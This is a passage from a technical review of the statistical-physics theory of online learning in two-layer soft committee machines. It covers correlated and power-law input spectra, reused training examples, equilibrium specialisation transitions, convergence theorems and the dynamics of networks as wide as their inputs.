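Saad and Solla's equations assume that the input components are uncorrelated and that the student sees each example only once. Ordinary training violates both assumptions, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values and most training runs use each photograph many times. Correlated inputs only make the equations longer, but reused examples are a more serious problem because a finite set of overlaps no longer describes the training.

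### Inputs with a general covariance

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. If the inputs are Gaussian, so are the activations, but the average of $x_iy_n$ is $\mathbf J_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\mathbf B_n$ instead of $\mathbf J_i\cdot\mathbf B_n$. The arcsine formula still gives the loss when the corresponding weighted overlaps replace $Q$, $R$ and $T$.

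The difficulty lies in predicting how the weighted overlaps change. Define

$$R^{(e)}_{in}=\mathbf J_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^e\mathbf B_n,\qquad \Delta R^{(e)}_{in}=\frac\eta N\,\delta_i\;\boldsymbol\xi^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^e\mathbf B_n ,$$

and similarly $Q^{(e)}$ and $T^{(e)}$. The loss depends on the overlaps with $e=1$. The average change of $R^{(e)}$ depends on how strongly $\boldsymbol\xi^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^e\mathbf B_n$ correlates with the activations, and these correlations are overlaps of order $e+1$. So the equation for order 1 contains order 2, the equation for order 2 contains order 3, and so on.

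Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, end this chain by using the fact that if $\Sigma$ has $d$ distinct eigenvalues, $\Sigma^d$ is a linear combination of lower powers. For two eigenvalues, for example, $\Sigma^2=(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\Sigma-\lambda_1\lambda_2I$. The overlaps of orders $0$ to $d-1$ therefore form a closed system, which is equivalent to tracking separate overlaps for each group of input directions with the same variance. With two student and two teacher units, there are seven changing overlaps per order, or 14 in total for two eigenvalues.

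Given the teacher's weighted overlaps and the starting values, these equations depend on the covariance only through its eigenvalues. In a test with $K=M=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, half of the input directions had variance 0.4, 30% had 1.2 and 20% had 1.6. The predicted loss agreed very well with the loss under SGD.

### How input variance changes the plateau

Suppose first that all input directions have the same variance $\lambda$ and that the teacher vectors have length one. Rescaling the inputs to unit variance turns this into the standard problem with teacher vectors of squared length $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta\lambda$. For $K=M=2$, the small-learning-rate theory of the plateau gives the following values.

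| Input variance $\lambda$ | Time for differences between units to grow by a factor of $e$ | Plateau loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.4/\eta$ | 0.032 |
| 1 | $15.2/\eta$ | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | $65/\eta$ | 0.0031 |
| 0.112 | $2{,}900/\eta$ | 0.00008 |

Low input variance thus has the same effect as short teacher vectors. The escape is slow, and the plateau is low because little of the teacher's output is nonlinear. For very small $\lambda$ the escape time grows as $1/\lambda^3$, whereas a linear network's learning time grows only as $1/\lambda$. When Yoshida and Okada integrated the full equations, they also found that plateaus became longer and lower as the variance fell. The last row uses the average variance they give for MNIST images, and they suggest that networks trained on such data may have plateaus too low and too long to notice.

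Spreading out the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ while keeping their average at 1 shortens the plateau for a random teacher. The student's updates point along the inputs, which are larger in directions of high variance, so on the plateau the differences between student vectors grow along $\Sigma\mathbf B_n$ instead of $\mathbf B_n$. Their growth rate is proportional to $T^{(2)}_{nn}=\mathbf B_n^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^2\mathbf B_n$. For a random teacher this is the average squared eigenvalue, which rises with the spread.

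Yoshida and Okada saw this shortening with two equal-sized groups of directions. For eigenvalues of 0.3 and 1.7, the average square is 1.49, so the time constant falls from $15.2/\eta$ to about $10.2/\eta$. Two equal groups can at most halve the time constant, because the average square cannot exceed 2. Small eigenvalues make the plateau harder to see by lowering it, while widely spread eigenvalues do so by shortening it.

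### Power-law spectra

In many real datasets the eigenvalues fall off as a power of their rank. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, study inputs with $L$ distinct eigenvalues

$$\lambda_l\propto\frac1{l^{1+b}},\qquad l=1,\dots,L,$$

each shared by $N/L$ directions and scaled so that the average is 1. The average squared eigenvalue then grows in proportion to $L$. For $b=1$ it is 4.5 at $L=10$ and about $0.4L$ for large $L$.

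Worschech and Rosenow find that, for large networks with $K=M$, the time to escape the plateau is proportional to $M^2/(\eta L)$. They divide the outputs by $\sqrt K$, so this is $M/(\eta L)$ in Saad and Solla's notation. In simulations with $K=M=2$, $b=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and 1,024 inputs, the plateau became shorter as they raised $L$ and eventually disappeared.

With many distinct eigenvalues, the plateau also differs from one teacher to the next. For $b=1$ and $L=N$, about 61% of the total input variance lies along a single direction. Two random teacher vectors are almost perpendicular, but both have some component along this direction, so their activations can be strongly correlated. The variance of the overlap $T^{(1)}_{nm}$ between two different teacher units is the average squared eigenvalue divided by $N$, or roughly $0.4\,L/N$. This variance goes to zero as $N$ grows if $L$ is fixed,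 but not if $L$ grows in proportion to $N$.

Large $L$ also removes the practical advantage of the overlap equations. With $K=M=2$ and $L=N=1{,}024$, there are 7,168 changing overlaps but only 2,048 student weights. Worschech and Rosenow rely on formulas for small learning rates instead.

The end of training slows down. Once the units have specialised, the student corrects its errors along each input direction at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. At time $\alpha$ it has learned the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold of order $1/(\eta\alpha)$, which are the first $l^*\propto\alpha^{1/(1+b)}$ ranks. The remaining directions contribute a loss proportional to the sum of their eigenvalues, which falls as $1/(l^*)^b$. Hence

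$$\epsilon_g\propto\alpha^{-b/(1+b)} .$$

For $b=1$, a student needs 100 times as many examples to reduce its loss by a factor of ten. Simulations with 40 student units, 40 teacher units and 512 inputs followed this power law. Once the student reaches the smallest eigenvalue, the power law ends and the loss again decays exponentially.

Linear networks follow the same law. Worschech and Rosenow fed CIFAR-5m images to a linear teacher and student, and with the measured eigenvalues, their formula agreed with the simulations. They estimated $b\approx0.3$, which implies a loss that falls only as $\alpha^{-0.23}$. When they trained only the student's components along the first $n$ directions, the final loss fell as $1/n^b$.

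### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The covariance determines the joint distribution of the activations only if that distribution is Gaussian. Bae and Jeong (2024), in *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, tested how far this condition can be relaxed. They used the hidden manifold model, in which each input is a nonlinear function of fewer latent variables and the teacher computes its label directly from those variables. For Gaussian latent variables, previous work had shown that the activations become Gaussian when the input and latent dimensions are both large, provided the weights are not too closely aligned with the matrix that generates the inputs.

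Bae and Jeong replaced the Gaussian latent variables with mixtures of several Gaussians. The student and teacher each had two hidden units, and they trained both layers of the student, using 500 latent variables, 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.2. They mainly report results for ReLU networks, with erf results in an appendix.

- Without standardisation, the runs matched the Gaussian equations only if the centres of the mixture lay within about 0.1 of zero. With wider mixtures, the loss and the overlaps moved away from the prediction.
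- After they rescaled each latent variable to mean zero and variance one, even mixtures with centres up to 10 from zero followed the Gaussian prediction. These distributions were still further from a Gaussian than some of the unstandardised mixtures that had failed.
- Standardised uniform, beta, Poisson, Laplace and Pareto variables also gave the Gaussian dynamics. The Lorentz distribution did not. It has no mean or variance, so standardising a sample from it doesn't help.

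Bae and Jeong attribute the agreement to the activation functions, whose averages they take to depend mainly on the mean and variance. A simpler explanation is that each teacher activation is a sum of 500 independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term, as long as the variance is finite. This does not apply to latent variables that all shift together, for example because they share a class label, since the shift does not average out in the sum.

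Another experiment imitated MNIST more closely, with latent variables fitted to 10,000 images and a teacher trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The runs stayed close to the prediction, but the teacher's accuracy was only 65.6%, so the task probably lacked most of the structure that makes digits recognisable.

### When examples come back

Now suppose the training examples are drawn at random from a fixed set of $P$ examples, with $P$ proportional to $N$. One step on an example changes the student's activation on that example by about $\eta\delta_i$, which does not shrink as $N$ grows. With fresh examples this doesn't matter, because each example is used only once. In a fixed set the example returns after about $P$ steps, and part of the earlier correction remains.

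When training examples are reused, the activation on a training example is the sum of a Gaussian part, as for any input, and the accumulated effect of earlier weight updates from that example. These updates depend nonlinearly on the activations, so the sum is not Gaussian. On new inputs the activations are still Gaussian, and the arcsine formula still gives the generalisation loss. But the weight updates average over the training set, where $Q$ and $R$ no longer determine the distribution of the activations.

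Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, showed this with perceptrons that output a sign. They trained a student with 10,000 inputs on 5,000 examples until it had seen each one about 100 times. The distribution of its activations on the training examples was clearly not Gaussian, and its shape depended on the learning rule.

To fix this, Coolen and Saad track the joint distribution of student and teacher activations on the training set, together with $Q$ and $R$. This distribution obeys a diffusion equation with an extra term for the jumps caused by repeated examples. Another term depends on the individual weights. To eliminate it, they assume that all weight vectors with the same $Q$, $R$ and activation distribution are equally likely. They then average over training sets with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials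 that calculates such averages from several copies of the system. They call the result dynamical replica theory.

For Hebbian learning, in which the update ignores the student's own output, the theory matched the exact solution wherever one was available. For the version that updates after every example, the match covered several quantities, including the generalisation error. The theory also agreed very well with simulations of two error-correcting rules. When the training set is much larger than $N$, it reduces to the older equations. Coolen and Saad treated only single-layer networks and noise-free tasks that the student can learn perfectly.

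In *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*, Xiong and Saad extended the theory to the soft committee machine with erf units. Solving the equations directly would require tens of thousands of variables even for $K=M=2$, so they simplified the equations for large training sets and assumed that the student's activations are Gaussian given the teacher activations and label noise.

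With $K=M=2$, $\eta=0.5$ and training sets of $N$, $2N$ and $5N$ examples, theory and simulation agreed well, but the networks stayed on the symmetric plateau. With $20N$ examples and $N=5{,}000$, the units specialised. The training and generalisation errors then decayed exponentially, but more slowly than with unlimited data.

When labels are noisy, training on a finite set of examples gives a higher error than training on unlimited data. Xiong and Saad's fits to simulations with $P=20N$ examples and label noise of $\sigma=0.3$ give a training error of 0.060 and an error of 0.077 on new noisy examples, of which 0.045 comes from the noise in the new labels. The excess error fell roughly as $N/P$ and grew as $\sigma^2$.

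Weight decay helps when training examples are reused, unlike in online learning. On the plateau, with $12N$ examples and $\sigma=0.6$, it lowered the generalisation error and barely changed the training error. It also lowered the final error in runs with weaker noise. Since weight decay is harmful with unlimited data, it must stop being useful above some training-set size, but Xiong and Saad could not calculate this size reliably. Their approximation is least accurate where the units begin to specialise, especially with strong noise, so it cannot predict when to stop training early.

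### Training to equilibrium on a fixed set

A simpler question is what the student looks like after very long training on $P$ examples. Statistical physicists assume that noisy training eventually visits each set of weights with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta P\epsilon_t}$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the training error and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which is smaller when training is noisier. Under this assumption, the symmetric plateau has a counterpart in training-set size, because below a critical size the units do not specialise however long training lasts.

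Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), solved this problem for erf networks with $K=M$ and weight vectors of fixed length one, in the limit of high temperature. In this limit only the combination $\hat\alpha=\beta P/(KN)$ matters. (Several of these papers call it $\alpha$, which here denotes learning time.) The equilibrium state minimises

$$f=\hat\alpha K\epsilon_g-s,$$

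where the loss uses outputs divided by $\sqrt K$, and the entropy $s$ measures how many sets of weights share the same overlaps. A larger training set gives more importance to the loss, and a smaller one to the entropy.

For two units, let $r$ be the common student–teacher overlap in the unspecialised state and $C$ the overlap between the student units. If each student unit's two overlaps with the teacher units move apart by $\Delta$, the loss term falls by $\frac{\hat\alpha}{\pi}\frac{r}{(4-r^2)^{3/2}}\Delta^2$, and the drop in entropy offsets this by $\frac{\Delta^2}{2(1-C)}$. With $r\approx0.483$ and $C\approx-0.003$, the two terms cancel at $\hat\alpha\approx23.7$, the value Biehl and colleagues found numerically. Above it, $\Delta$ grows continuously from zero as $\sqrt{\hat\alpha-23.7}$.

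With two student units, the transition is continuous because exchanging them turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$, so $f$ contains only even powers of $\Delta$. With three or more units, a cubic term can appear, and a second minimum can then form at a finite $\Delta$ while the unspecialised one is still stable. The student then jumps from one minimum to the other. For five units, the specialised minimum appears at $\hat\alpha=44.3$ and becomes the deeper one at 46.6, but the unspecialised one remains stable until 62.8. For large $K$, it remains stable until $\hat\alpha=4\pi K$, so a student can stay stuck there even with far more data than specialisation requires.

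In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik used the replica method to analyse large $K$ at any temperature. The transition is again abrupt. For error-free training ($\beta\to\infty$), the student jumps to perfect generalisation at $P=KN$, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. The unspecialised state has a loss of $\frac13-\frac1\pi\approx0.015$, twice the online plateau's loss per teacher unit. The loss is higher because the student vectors must have length one here, which gives the student's output a nonlinear part as large as the teacher's but unrelated to it.

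They compared the theory with SGD on a fixed set of 7,500 examples, with ten hidden units, 150 inputs and weight vectors rescaled to fixed length after each step. The plateaus had the predicted combinations of training and generalisation error when the learning rate was below about 2, which is 0.2 in Saad and Solla's convention. The error rose sharply near a learning rate of 5, or 0.5 in that convention. In the online theory, the largest stable learning rate for ten units is about 0.53.

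The Hermite expansion explains why Afanah and Rosenow, who used the same replica method, found a continuous transition for ReLU units. For large $K$, the entropy cost of a small specialisation $\Delta$ is proportional to $\Delta^2$. The lowest nonlinear part of erf is cubic, so specialisation lowers the loss only in proportion to $\Delta^3$, which is too little to pay for a small $\Delta$. ReLU has a quadratic part, so the gain is also proportional to $\Delta^2$ and outweighs the cost once there are enough examples. This happens at

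$$\frac{P}{KN}=\frac{2\pi}\beta+\frac{\pi-2}2 ,$$

which falls to about 0.57 for error-free training, compared with 1 for erf.

Far above the transition, the activation function no longer matters. The loss approaches $1/(2\hat\alpha)$ for both, because each of the $KN$ weights contributes the same amount of thermal noise, $1/(2\beta P)$. (Biehl and colleagues print $2/\hat\alpha$, but their own solution for large $K$ gives $1/(2\hat\alpha)$.)

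All these calculations assume far fewer hidden units than inputs. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) removes this restriction for ReLU students at high temperature, and again gives results as a function of $\hat\alpha$. A student with $K\ge N$ has more overlaps than weights, so the paper replaces the individual overlaps with three sums over all units. If the teacher is much narrower than the input ($M\ll N$), the transition stays near $\hat\alpha=2\pi$ for every student width, and widening the student only lowers the plateau. If $M/N$ is not small, the transition disappears and the loss falls smoothly. At $K=M=N$ the loss stays at 0.011 regardless of the number of examples.

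The results for wide teachers are less certain because the calculation keeps only the lowest powers of the overlaps in the loss. This approximation gives a loss of 0.011 even for a perfect copy of the teacher. It also leaves out the squared overlaps between student units, which would add about 0.04 for a random student with $K=M=N$. The constant loss at that size may therefore come from the approximation.

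## Proofs that the equations hold, and how they change with learning rate and width

Saad and Solla argued that the random parts of the weight updates average out when the input dimension $N$ is large, and physicists relied on this argument for more than twenty years. Proofs for two-layer networks began to appear in 2019. They bound how far a real network can deviate from the equations, and they extend the equations to learning rates and widths that change with $N$.

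### The theorem of 2019

Collect all the overlaps in one vector $m$. After $\mu$ training steps the network's actual overlaps are $m^\mu$, and the equations predict $m(\alpha)$ at $\alpha=\mu/N$. Goldt and colleagues proved that for any fixed training time $\alpha_{\max}$

$$\max_{\mu\le N\alpha_{\max}}\mathbb E\,\big\|m^\mu-m(\mu/N)\big\|\;\le\;\frac{C(\alpha_{\max})}{\sqrt N}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the training time but not on $N$, so four times as many inputs halve the bound. The theorem also covers students that train their output weights. It makes four assumptions:

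- The inputs and the label noise are Gaussian, and each step uses a fresh example.
- The activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- The starting overlaps are fixed numbers that do not grow with $N$.
- The numbers of hidden units, the learning rates and the noise level stay finite.

Erf and tanh satisfy the second assumption, but linear and ReLU units do not because their outputs are unbounded. The theorem therefore does not cover the paper's linear and ReLU experiments.

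The proof bounds the average and the random part of each step separately. The average change of an overlap in one step equals the right-hand side of its equation divided by $N$, up to an error of order $N^{-3/2}$, which arises because the squared length of an input differs from $N$ by a relative amount of about $1/\sqrt N$. Over $N\alpha_{\max}$ steps, these errors add up to at most order $1/\sqrt N$. The random part of one step has a variance of order $1/N^2$, and these variances add up over the run to give a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, in line with the physicists' argument.

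Errors in the overlaps also carry over into later updates. To bound them, Goldt and colleagues compare the network with an artificial process that receives the same noise, and then compare that process with a step-by-step solution of the equations. The right-hand sides are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the overlaps changes them by at most a constant multiple of that change, so an error can grow at most exponentially with $\alpha$.

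### A sharper bound

Veiga and colleagues closed several gaps in this proof. The main one concerned the squared lengths $Q_{ii}$, which could in principle grow without limit and make single steps arbitrarily large. They showed that these lengths stay under control within a fixed training time. For a fixed learning rate, their bound on the largest error in any overlap is

$$\mathbb E\,\max_{\text{overlaps}}\big|m^\mu-m(\alpha)\big|\;\le\;e^{C\alpha}\,\frac{\log K}{\sqrt N}.$$

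The bound shows how the error depends on training time, and it barely grows with the number of student units. It also requires less of the activation function, which only has to be Lipschitz. ReLU is Lipschitz, but the right-hand sides of its equations are not Lipschitz where two weight vectors are parallel. The proof therefore fails when a ReLU student learns successfully, because its weight vectors become parallel to the teacher's.

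### Whether the bounds cover the plateau

The theorems hold for a fixed training time, but the plateau's length grows with $\log N$. The factor $e^{C\alpha}$ determines whether the bound covers the whole plateau.

For the three-unit student at a small learning rate, differences between its units grow at a rate of $0.046\,\eta$ on the plateau, while the fastest decaying pattern shrinks at $3.23\,\eta$. The Lipschitz constant limits changes in every direction, so $C$ must be at least $3.23\,\eta$. With $N=784$ and $\eta=0.1$, the bound then exceeds one at $\alpha\approx10$, but the student needs a few hundred units of $\alpha$ to leave the plateau.

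A more careful proof could use the fact that decaying patterns do not amplify errors, but at best the error would still grow at the same rate as the differences between units. Those differences also start at about $1/\sqrt N$, so when they reach order one, the error can too. The noise from single examples therefore shifts the end of the plateau by an amount that neither shrinks nor grows with $N$, which becomes small relative to a plateau of length $\log N$.

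In practice the shift is modest. For three units at $\eta=0.1$, with student vectors that start at length one, the noise adds, by a rough estimate, less than a tenth to the squared starting differences. This would explain why simulations follow the equations through the plateau when both start from the same overlaps.

When the student starts from random weights, its initial overlaps with the teacher go to zero as $N$ goes to infinity, and with an isotropic teacher the equations then keep the student on the plateau forever. The theorem therefore shows only that a large enough network is still on the plateau at any given $\alpha$. Veiga and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their simulations by starting each student vector as a random combination of teacher vectors, which makes the initial overlaps independent of $N$ and shortens the plateau. They left the random start of a two-layer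 network as an open question.

Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, proved a theorem about the fluctuations that the equations miss when there is a single hidden unit. It covers activation functions with an information exponent of at least two, which excludes erf. For these functions, the equations predict that the overlap $R$ stays at zero for all fixed $\alpha$ after a random start. The rescaled overlap $\sqrt N R$ still moves, as a random walk with a drift towards or away from zero. If the exponent is three or more and the length of the student's vector has settled, the drift is towards zero. If the exponent is two, the drift can go either way, and for the activation $x^2$ its direction depends on the learning rate and the label noise. The symmetric plateau of an erf network resembles the case with an outward drift,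 since small differences between its units grow.

### The phase diagram

Veiga and colleagues also let the learning rate $\gamma$ scale with the input dimension $N$ as $N^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ may be negative, and the number of student units $K$ as $N^\kappa$. Their networks average the hidden units instead of summing them, so the step of each student vector is proportional to $\gamma/K$, which scales as $N^{-(\kappa+\delta)}$.

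The terms that move the student towards the teacher are proportional to the step size, while the noise term (the $\eta^2$ term in Saad and Solla's equations) is proportional to its square. Their ratio depends only on $\kappa+\delta$, so this sum determines whether the noise dominates.

| $\kappa+\delta$ | Regime | Examples per unit of learning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Perfect learning | $N^{1+\kappa+\delta}$ | Noise drops out, and the final loss goes to zero |
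| 0 | Noise-limited | $N$ | Final loss proportional to learning rate and noise variance |
| Between $-\tfrac12$ and 0 | Noise-dominated | $N^{1+2(\kappa+\delta)}$ | Student–teacher overlaps stay at their starting values |
| Below $-\tfrac12$ | No deterministic description | – | The theorem makes no prediction |

Saad and Solla's 1995 setting is the point $\delta=\kappa=0$ in the noise-limited regime. When student and teacher have the same size, averaging the outputs turns a learning rate of $\gamma$ into $\eta=\gamma/K^2$ in their notation, so $\eta K$ stays constant along the noise-limited line. The largest stable learning rate, about $\sqrt3\pi/K$, also scales as $1/K$, so the noise-dominated regime corresponds to learning rates far above the stable limit.

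Moving from the noise-limited line into the perfect-learning region multiplies the number of examples needed by $N^{\kappa+\delta}$ and divides the final loss by the same factor. Veiga and colleagues tested the loss scaling with eight student units, four teacher units and a fixed width. With $\delta=\frac12$ the final loss should fall as $N^{-0.5}$, and the exponents they measured at three noise levels were $-0.458$, $-0.494$ and $-0.497$. With $\delta=\frac14$ the predicted exponent is $-0.25$, and the fits were rougher, giving $-0.201$, $-0.295$ and $-0.201$.

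In the noise-dominated regime, each step adds more length in irrelevant directions than the gradient can remove, so the student's vectors change without turning towards the teacher's. At $\kappa+\delta=-\frac12$, a single example changes $Q$ by an amount of order one, so the changes no longer average out over many examples and the bound no longer shrinks with $N$.

Veiga and colleagues call the final loss on the noise-limited line a plateau, but it is different from the symmetric plateau. The symmetric plateau occurs even with noise-free labels, and the student eventually leaves it by specialising. The noise-limited plateau comes after specialisation and lasts until the learning rate is lowered. Their simulations with noisy labels show the symmetric plateau followed by the noise-limited one. In the perfect-learning regime, the noise-limited plateau disappears, but the student still has to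 get through the symmetric plateau.

### Small steps and the input dimension

The same equations hold outside the limit of large $N$. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, restated the bound as

$$\max_{\text{overlaps}}\big|m^\mu-m(t)\big|\;\le\;e^{Ct}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{KN}},\qquad t=\frac{\gamma\mu}{KN},$$

provided that the weight vectors stay bounded and $\gamma/K$ is not large. The square root is small if the input has many dimensions, if the student has many units, or if the learning rate is low. Any one of these is enough.

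Taking the learning rate to zero at fixed $N$ gives the gradient-flow limit, in which the $\eta^2$ term drops out. The remaining equations contain only the overlaps, and their averages are exact for every $N$ when the inputs are Gaussian. Two networks with the same starting overlaps therefore follow the same loss curve in the time $t$, even if their input dimensions differ. Arnaboldi and colleagues confirmed this with low-dimensional simulations of ten student units learning from five teacher units.

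In the gradient-flow limit, $N$ therefore affects the learning curve only through the starting overlaps, which are about $1/\sqrt N$ for random weights.

### The link to mean-field theory

Mean-field theory studies networks with very many hidden units by tracking the distribution of the units' weight vectors, which obeys a partial differential equation. The distribution is over an $N$-dimensional space, so the equation is hard to solve unless $N$ is small. Saad and Solla's approach instead becomes harder to use as the number of hidden units $K$ grows, because the number of overlaps grows as $K^2$.

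Arnaboldi and colleagues connected the two for a teacher with a fixed number of units, $M$. They split each student vector into a part in the space of the teacher vectors, which takes $M$ numbers to describe, and a perpendicular remainder. If the starting vectors have no preferred direction, the remainders keep pointing in random directions, and only their lengths matter. Each student unit then takes $M+1$ numbers to describe. For a student with 1,000 units and a teacher with five, this gives 6,000 variables instead of 505,500 overlaps.

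This works because the output averages over all the units, so the overlap between the remainders of any two units hardly matters. The resulting error in the loss is of order $1/\sqrt K$, up to a logarithm. If $N$ is also large, one can treat different remainders as exactly perpendicular, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Both bounds again contain a factor that grows exponentially with training time. As $K$ goes to infinity, the reduced variables follow a mean-field equation in $M+1$ dimensions, whatever the input dimension.

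### Networks as wide as their inputs

When the teacher grows too, describing each unit by $M+1$ numbers no longer simplifies the problem. With $K=M=N=1{,}000$, there are 1.5 million changing overlaps and only a million student weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Shu Zhou, Jean Barbier and Sebastian Goldt, October 2026) studies this case, with a student and teacher of equal width that grows in proportion to $N$. The teacher's weights are random, and the labels are free of noise. After each step, the student's weights are rescaled by a common factor so that the average squared length of its weight vectors stays at one.

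Instead of following every overlap, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt follow averages of their powers:

$$\bar R_\ell=\frac1K\sum_{i,n}R_{in}^{\,\ell},\qquad \bar Q_\ell=\frac1K\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^{\,\ell},\qquad \bar T_\ell=\frac1K\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}^{\,\ell}.$$

Degree $\ell$ of the Hermite expansion contributes a term to the loss proportional to $\bar Q_\ell+\bar T_\ell-2\bar R_\ell$. Before specialisation, the averages with $\ell=1$ and $\ell=2$ are enough to predict the loss.

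**The linear stage.** For erf units, and in Saad and Solla's notation, the averages with $\ell=1$ obey

$$\frac{d\bar R_1}{d\alpha}=\frac{\eta K}\pi\,(\bar T_1-\bar R_1),\qquad \frac{d\bar Q_1}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta K}\pi\,(\bar R_1-\bar Q_1).$$

The student's summed weight vector approaches the teacher's exponentially, at rate $\eta K/\pi$. When $\eta K$ is of order one, this takes a number of examples proportional to $N$.

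**The quadratic stage.** If the activation function has a quadratic part, with Hermite coefficient $\mu_2$, the student learns that next:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{d\bar R_2}{d\alpha}&=\frac{2\eta K\mu_2^2}{N}\Big[\bar T_2-\bar Q_2+\frac NK\,\bar R_2(\bar Q_2-\bar R_2)\Big],\\ \frac{d\bar Q_2}{d\alpha}&=\frac{4\eta K\mu_2^2}{N}\Big[2(\bar R_2-\bar Q_2)+\frac NK(\bar R_2+\bar T_2-2\bar Q_2)+\frac NK\,\bar Q_2(\bar Q_2-\bar R_2)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

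These equations rest on Gaussian closure, the assumption that any few overlaps are jointly Gaussian. The stage takes about $N^2$ examples. At its end, the student has learned the teacher's weights up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units, so it has the right quadratic function without matching any single teacher unit. With $K=N$, the average $\bar R_2$ rises from 1 to 2, so a typical student–teacher overlap grows by only 41% and stays tiny.

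In simulations with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs, the closed equations predicted the loss of ReLU, ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh networks up to the plateau that precedes specialisation. Erf has no quadratic part, so an erf student goes straight from the linear stage to this plateau. Its loss there is about 0.015 per teacher unit, the same as for fixed-length students trained to equilibrium, and the cause is the same.

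### How long a wide network takes to specialise

Let $r$ be the lowest degree above two in the activation function's Hermite expansion, which is 3 for erf and tanh and 4 for ReLU. Let $v_r$ be the variance of that part and $a$ the average squared slope of a unit. On the plateau, a single student–teacher overlap $\omega$ changes on average as

$$\frac{d\omega}{d\alpha}\approx\eta\,r\,v_r\,\omega^{r-1}-\eta^2Kv_r\,a\,\omega .$$

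The first term pulls the student unit towards the teacher unit. The second is the shrinkage caused by noisy steps and the rescaling of the weights. Each student unit begins with random overlaps with the $K$ teacher units. When $K=N$, the largest of these is about $\sqrt{2\log K/K}$, somewhat larger than a typical one, and specialisation starts from this overlap.

If the noise is negligible, integrating the first term gives the time to specialise. For erf with $K=N=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.2/K$, it comes to about a billion examples, or a thousand per weight. To keep the noise term smaller than the first term at the start, one has to lower the learning rate as the network grows, which makes specialisation slower. The number of examples then scales as

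$$\frac{K^r}{(\log K)^{r-2}} .$$

| Number of examples needed | erf, tanh ($r=3$) | ReLU ($r=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta K$ fixed, noise negligible | $K^{5/2}/\sqrt{\log K}$ | $K^3/\log K$ |
| Learning rate low enough to control the noise | $K^3/\log K$ | $K^4/(\log K)^2$ |

A single student unit needs about $N^{r-1}$ examples to learn a single teacher unit, where $r$ is the information exponent. The wide network needs $K$ times as many, because each teacher unit contributes only a small part of the output and the student has to separate that part from the others.

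Zhou, Barbier and Goldt tested the formula for fixed $\eta K$ with activation functions of degree $r=3$ to 6 and networks of up to 560 units and 560 inputs. The measured times closely matched the formula, so these networks specialised as if there were no noise. They attribute this to quadratic shielding. Individual examples constantly disturb the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, but gradient descent repairs these parts much faster than the student specialises, so most of the noise never accumulates. Under this explanation, the admissible learning rate rises by a constant factor, about 75 for ReLU, but still scales with the same power of $K$.

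The test supports shielding more strongly at high degrees. It used a learning rate of 0.1 in a convention where $\eta=0.2/K$. For $r=3$ and 560 units, the noise estimate without shielding already allows a rate of about 0.16, so no shielding is needed. For $r=6$, it allows only about 0.05 at 100 units and much less at larger widths. Measurements of how far the overlaps wander on the plateau also showed the noise weakening over long times, as shielding predicts. The calculation assumes that the student keeps the learned parts exactly right, which SGD does only approximately. All these times are estimates supported by simulations, and no theorem proves them.

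### After specialisation

Once specialisation begins, the overlaps stop being Gaussian. About $K$ of the $K^2$ student–teacher overlaps become large while the rest stay near $1/\sqrt N$, and several student units may at first align with the same teacher unit. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt found no small set of variables that describes this stage.

The last stage is simpler, because each student unit then has a fixed partner. If all the matched overlaps have the same value $\omega$, their equation becomes

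$$\frac{d\omega}{d\alpha}=\eta\,(1-\omega^2)\sum_{\ell\ge3}\ell\,v_\ell\,\omega^{\ell-1},$$

where $v_\ell$ is the variance of the part of degree $\ell$. For erf all matched overlaps approach 1, while for ReLU those that start out negative go to $-1$, which gives the anti-aligned units described earlier. Near the end, $1-\omega$ for erf shrinks at a rate of $0.098\,\eta$, the same rate at which narrow networks remove their errors in irrelevant directions at small learning rates.

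If every student unit starts with a small but definite overlap with its own teacher unit, a description with five variables reproduces the simulated training curves. It treats the matched overlaps as one common value and all the others as a Gaussian background. A randomly initialised student has no such matching at the start, so this description leaves out the specialisation transition.

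## What the model has and has not predicted about practical networks

The theorems in the previous section compare Saad and Solla's equations with networks that learn from a teacher. Most networks used in practice are deeper and learn from images or text without a teacher, so nobody can compute the overlaps $R$. The symmetric plateau is the easiest of the model's predictions to look for because it appears in the loss, which can always be measured.

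### Plateaus in real training curves

During the 1990s, researchers reported plateaus in many practical training runs. Theorists traced them to a symmetry that all layered networks share, so plateaus seemed inevitable. But Yoshida and Okada point out that they seldom occur in current practice. They trained two small ReLU networks from 100 random starts each. The loss curves had plateaus for the network that learned to classify irises from four measurements per flower, but no visible plateaus for the one that learned to recognise MNIST digits.

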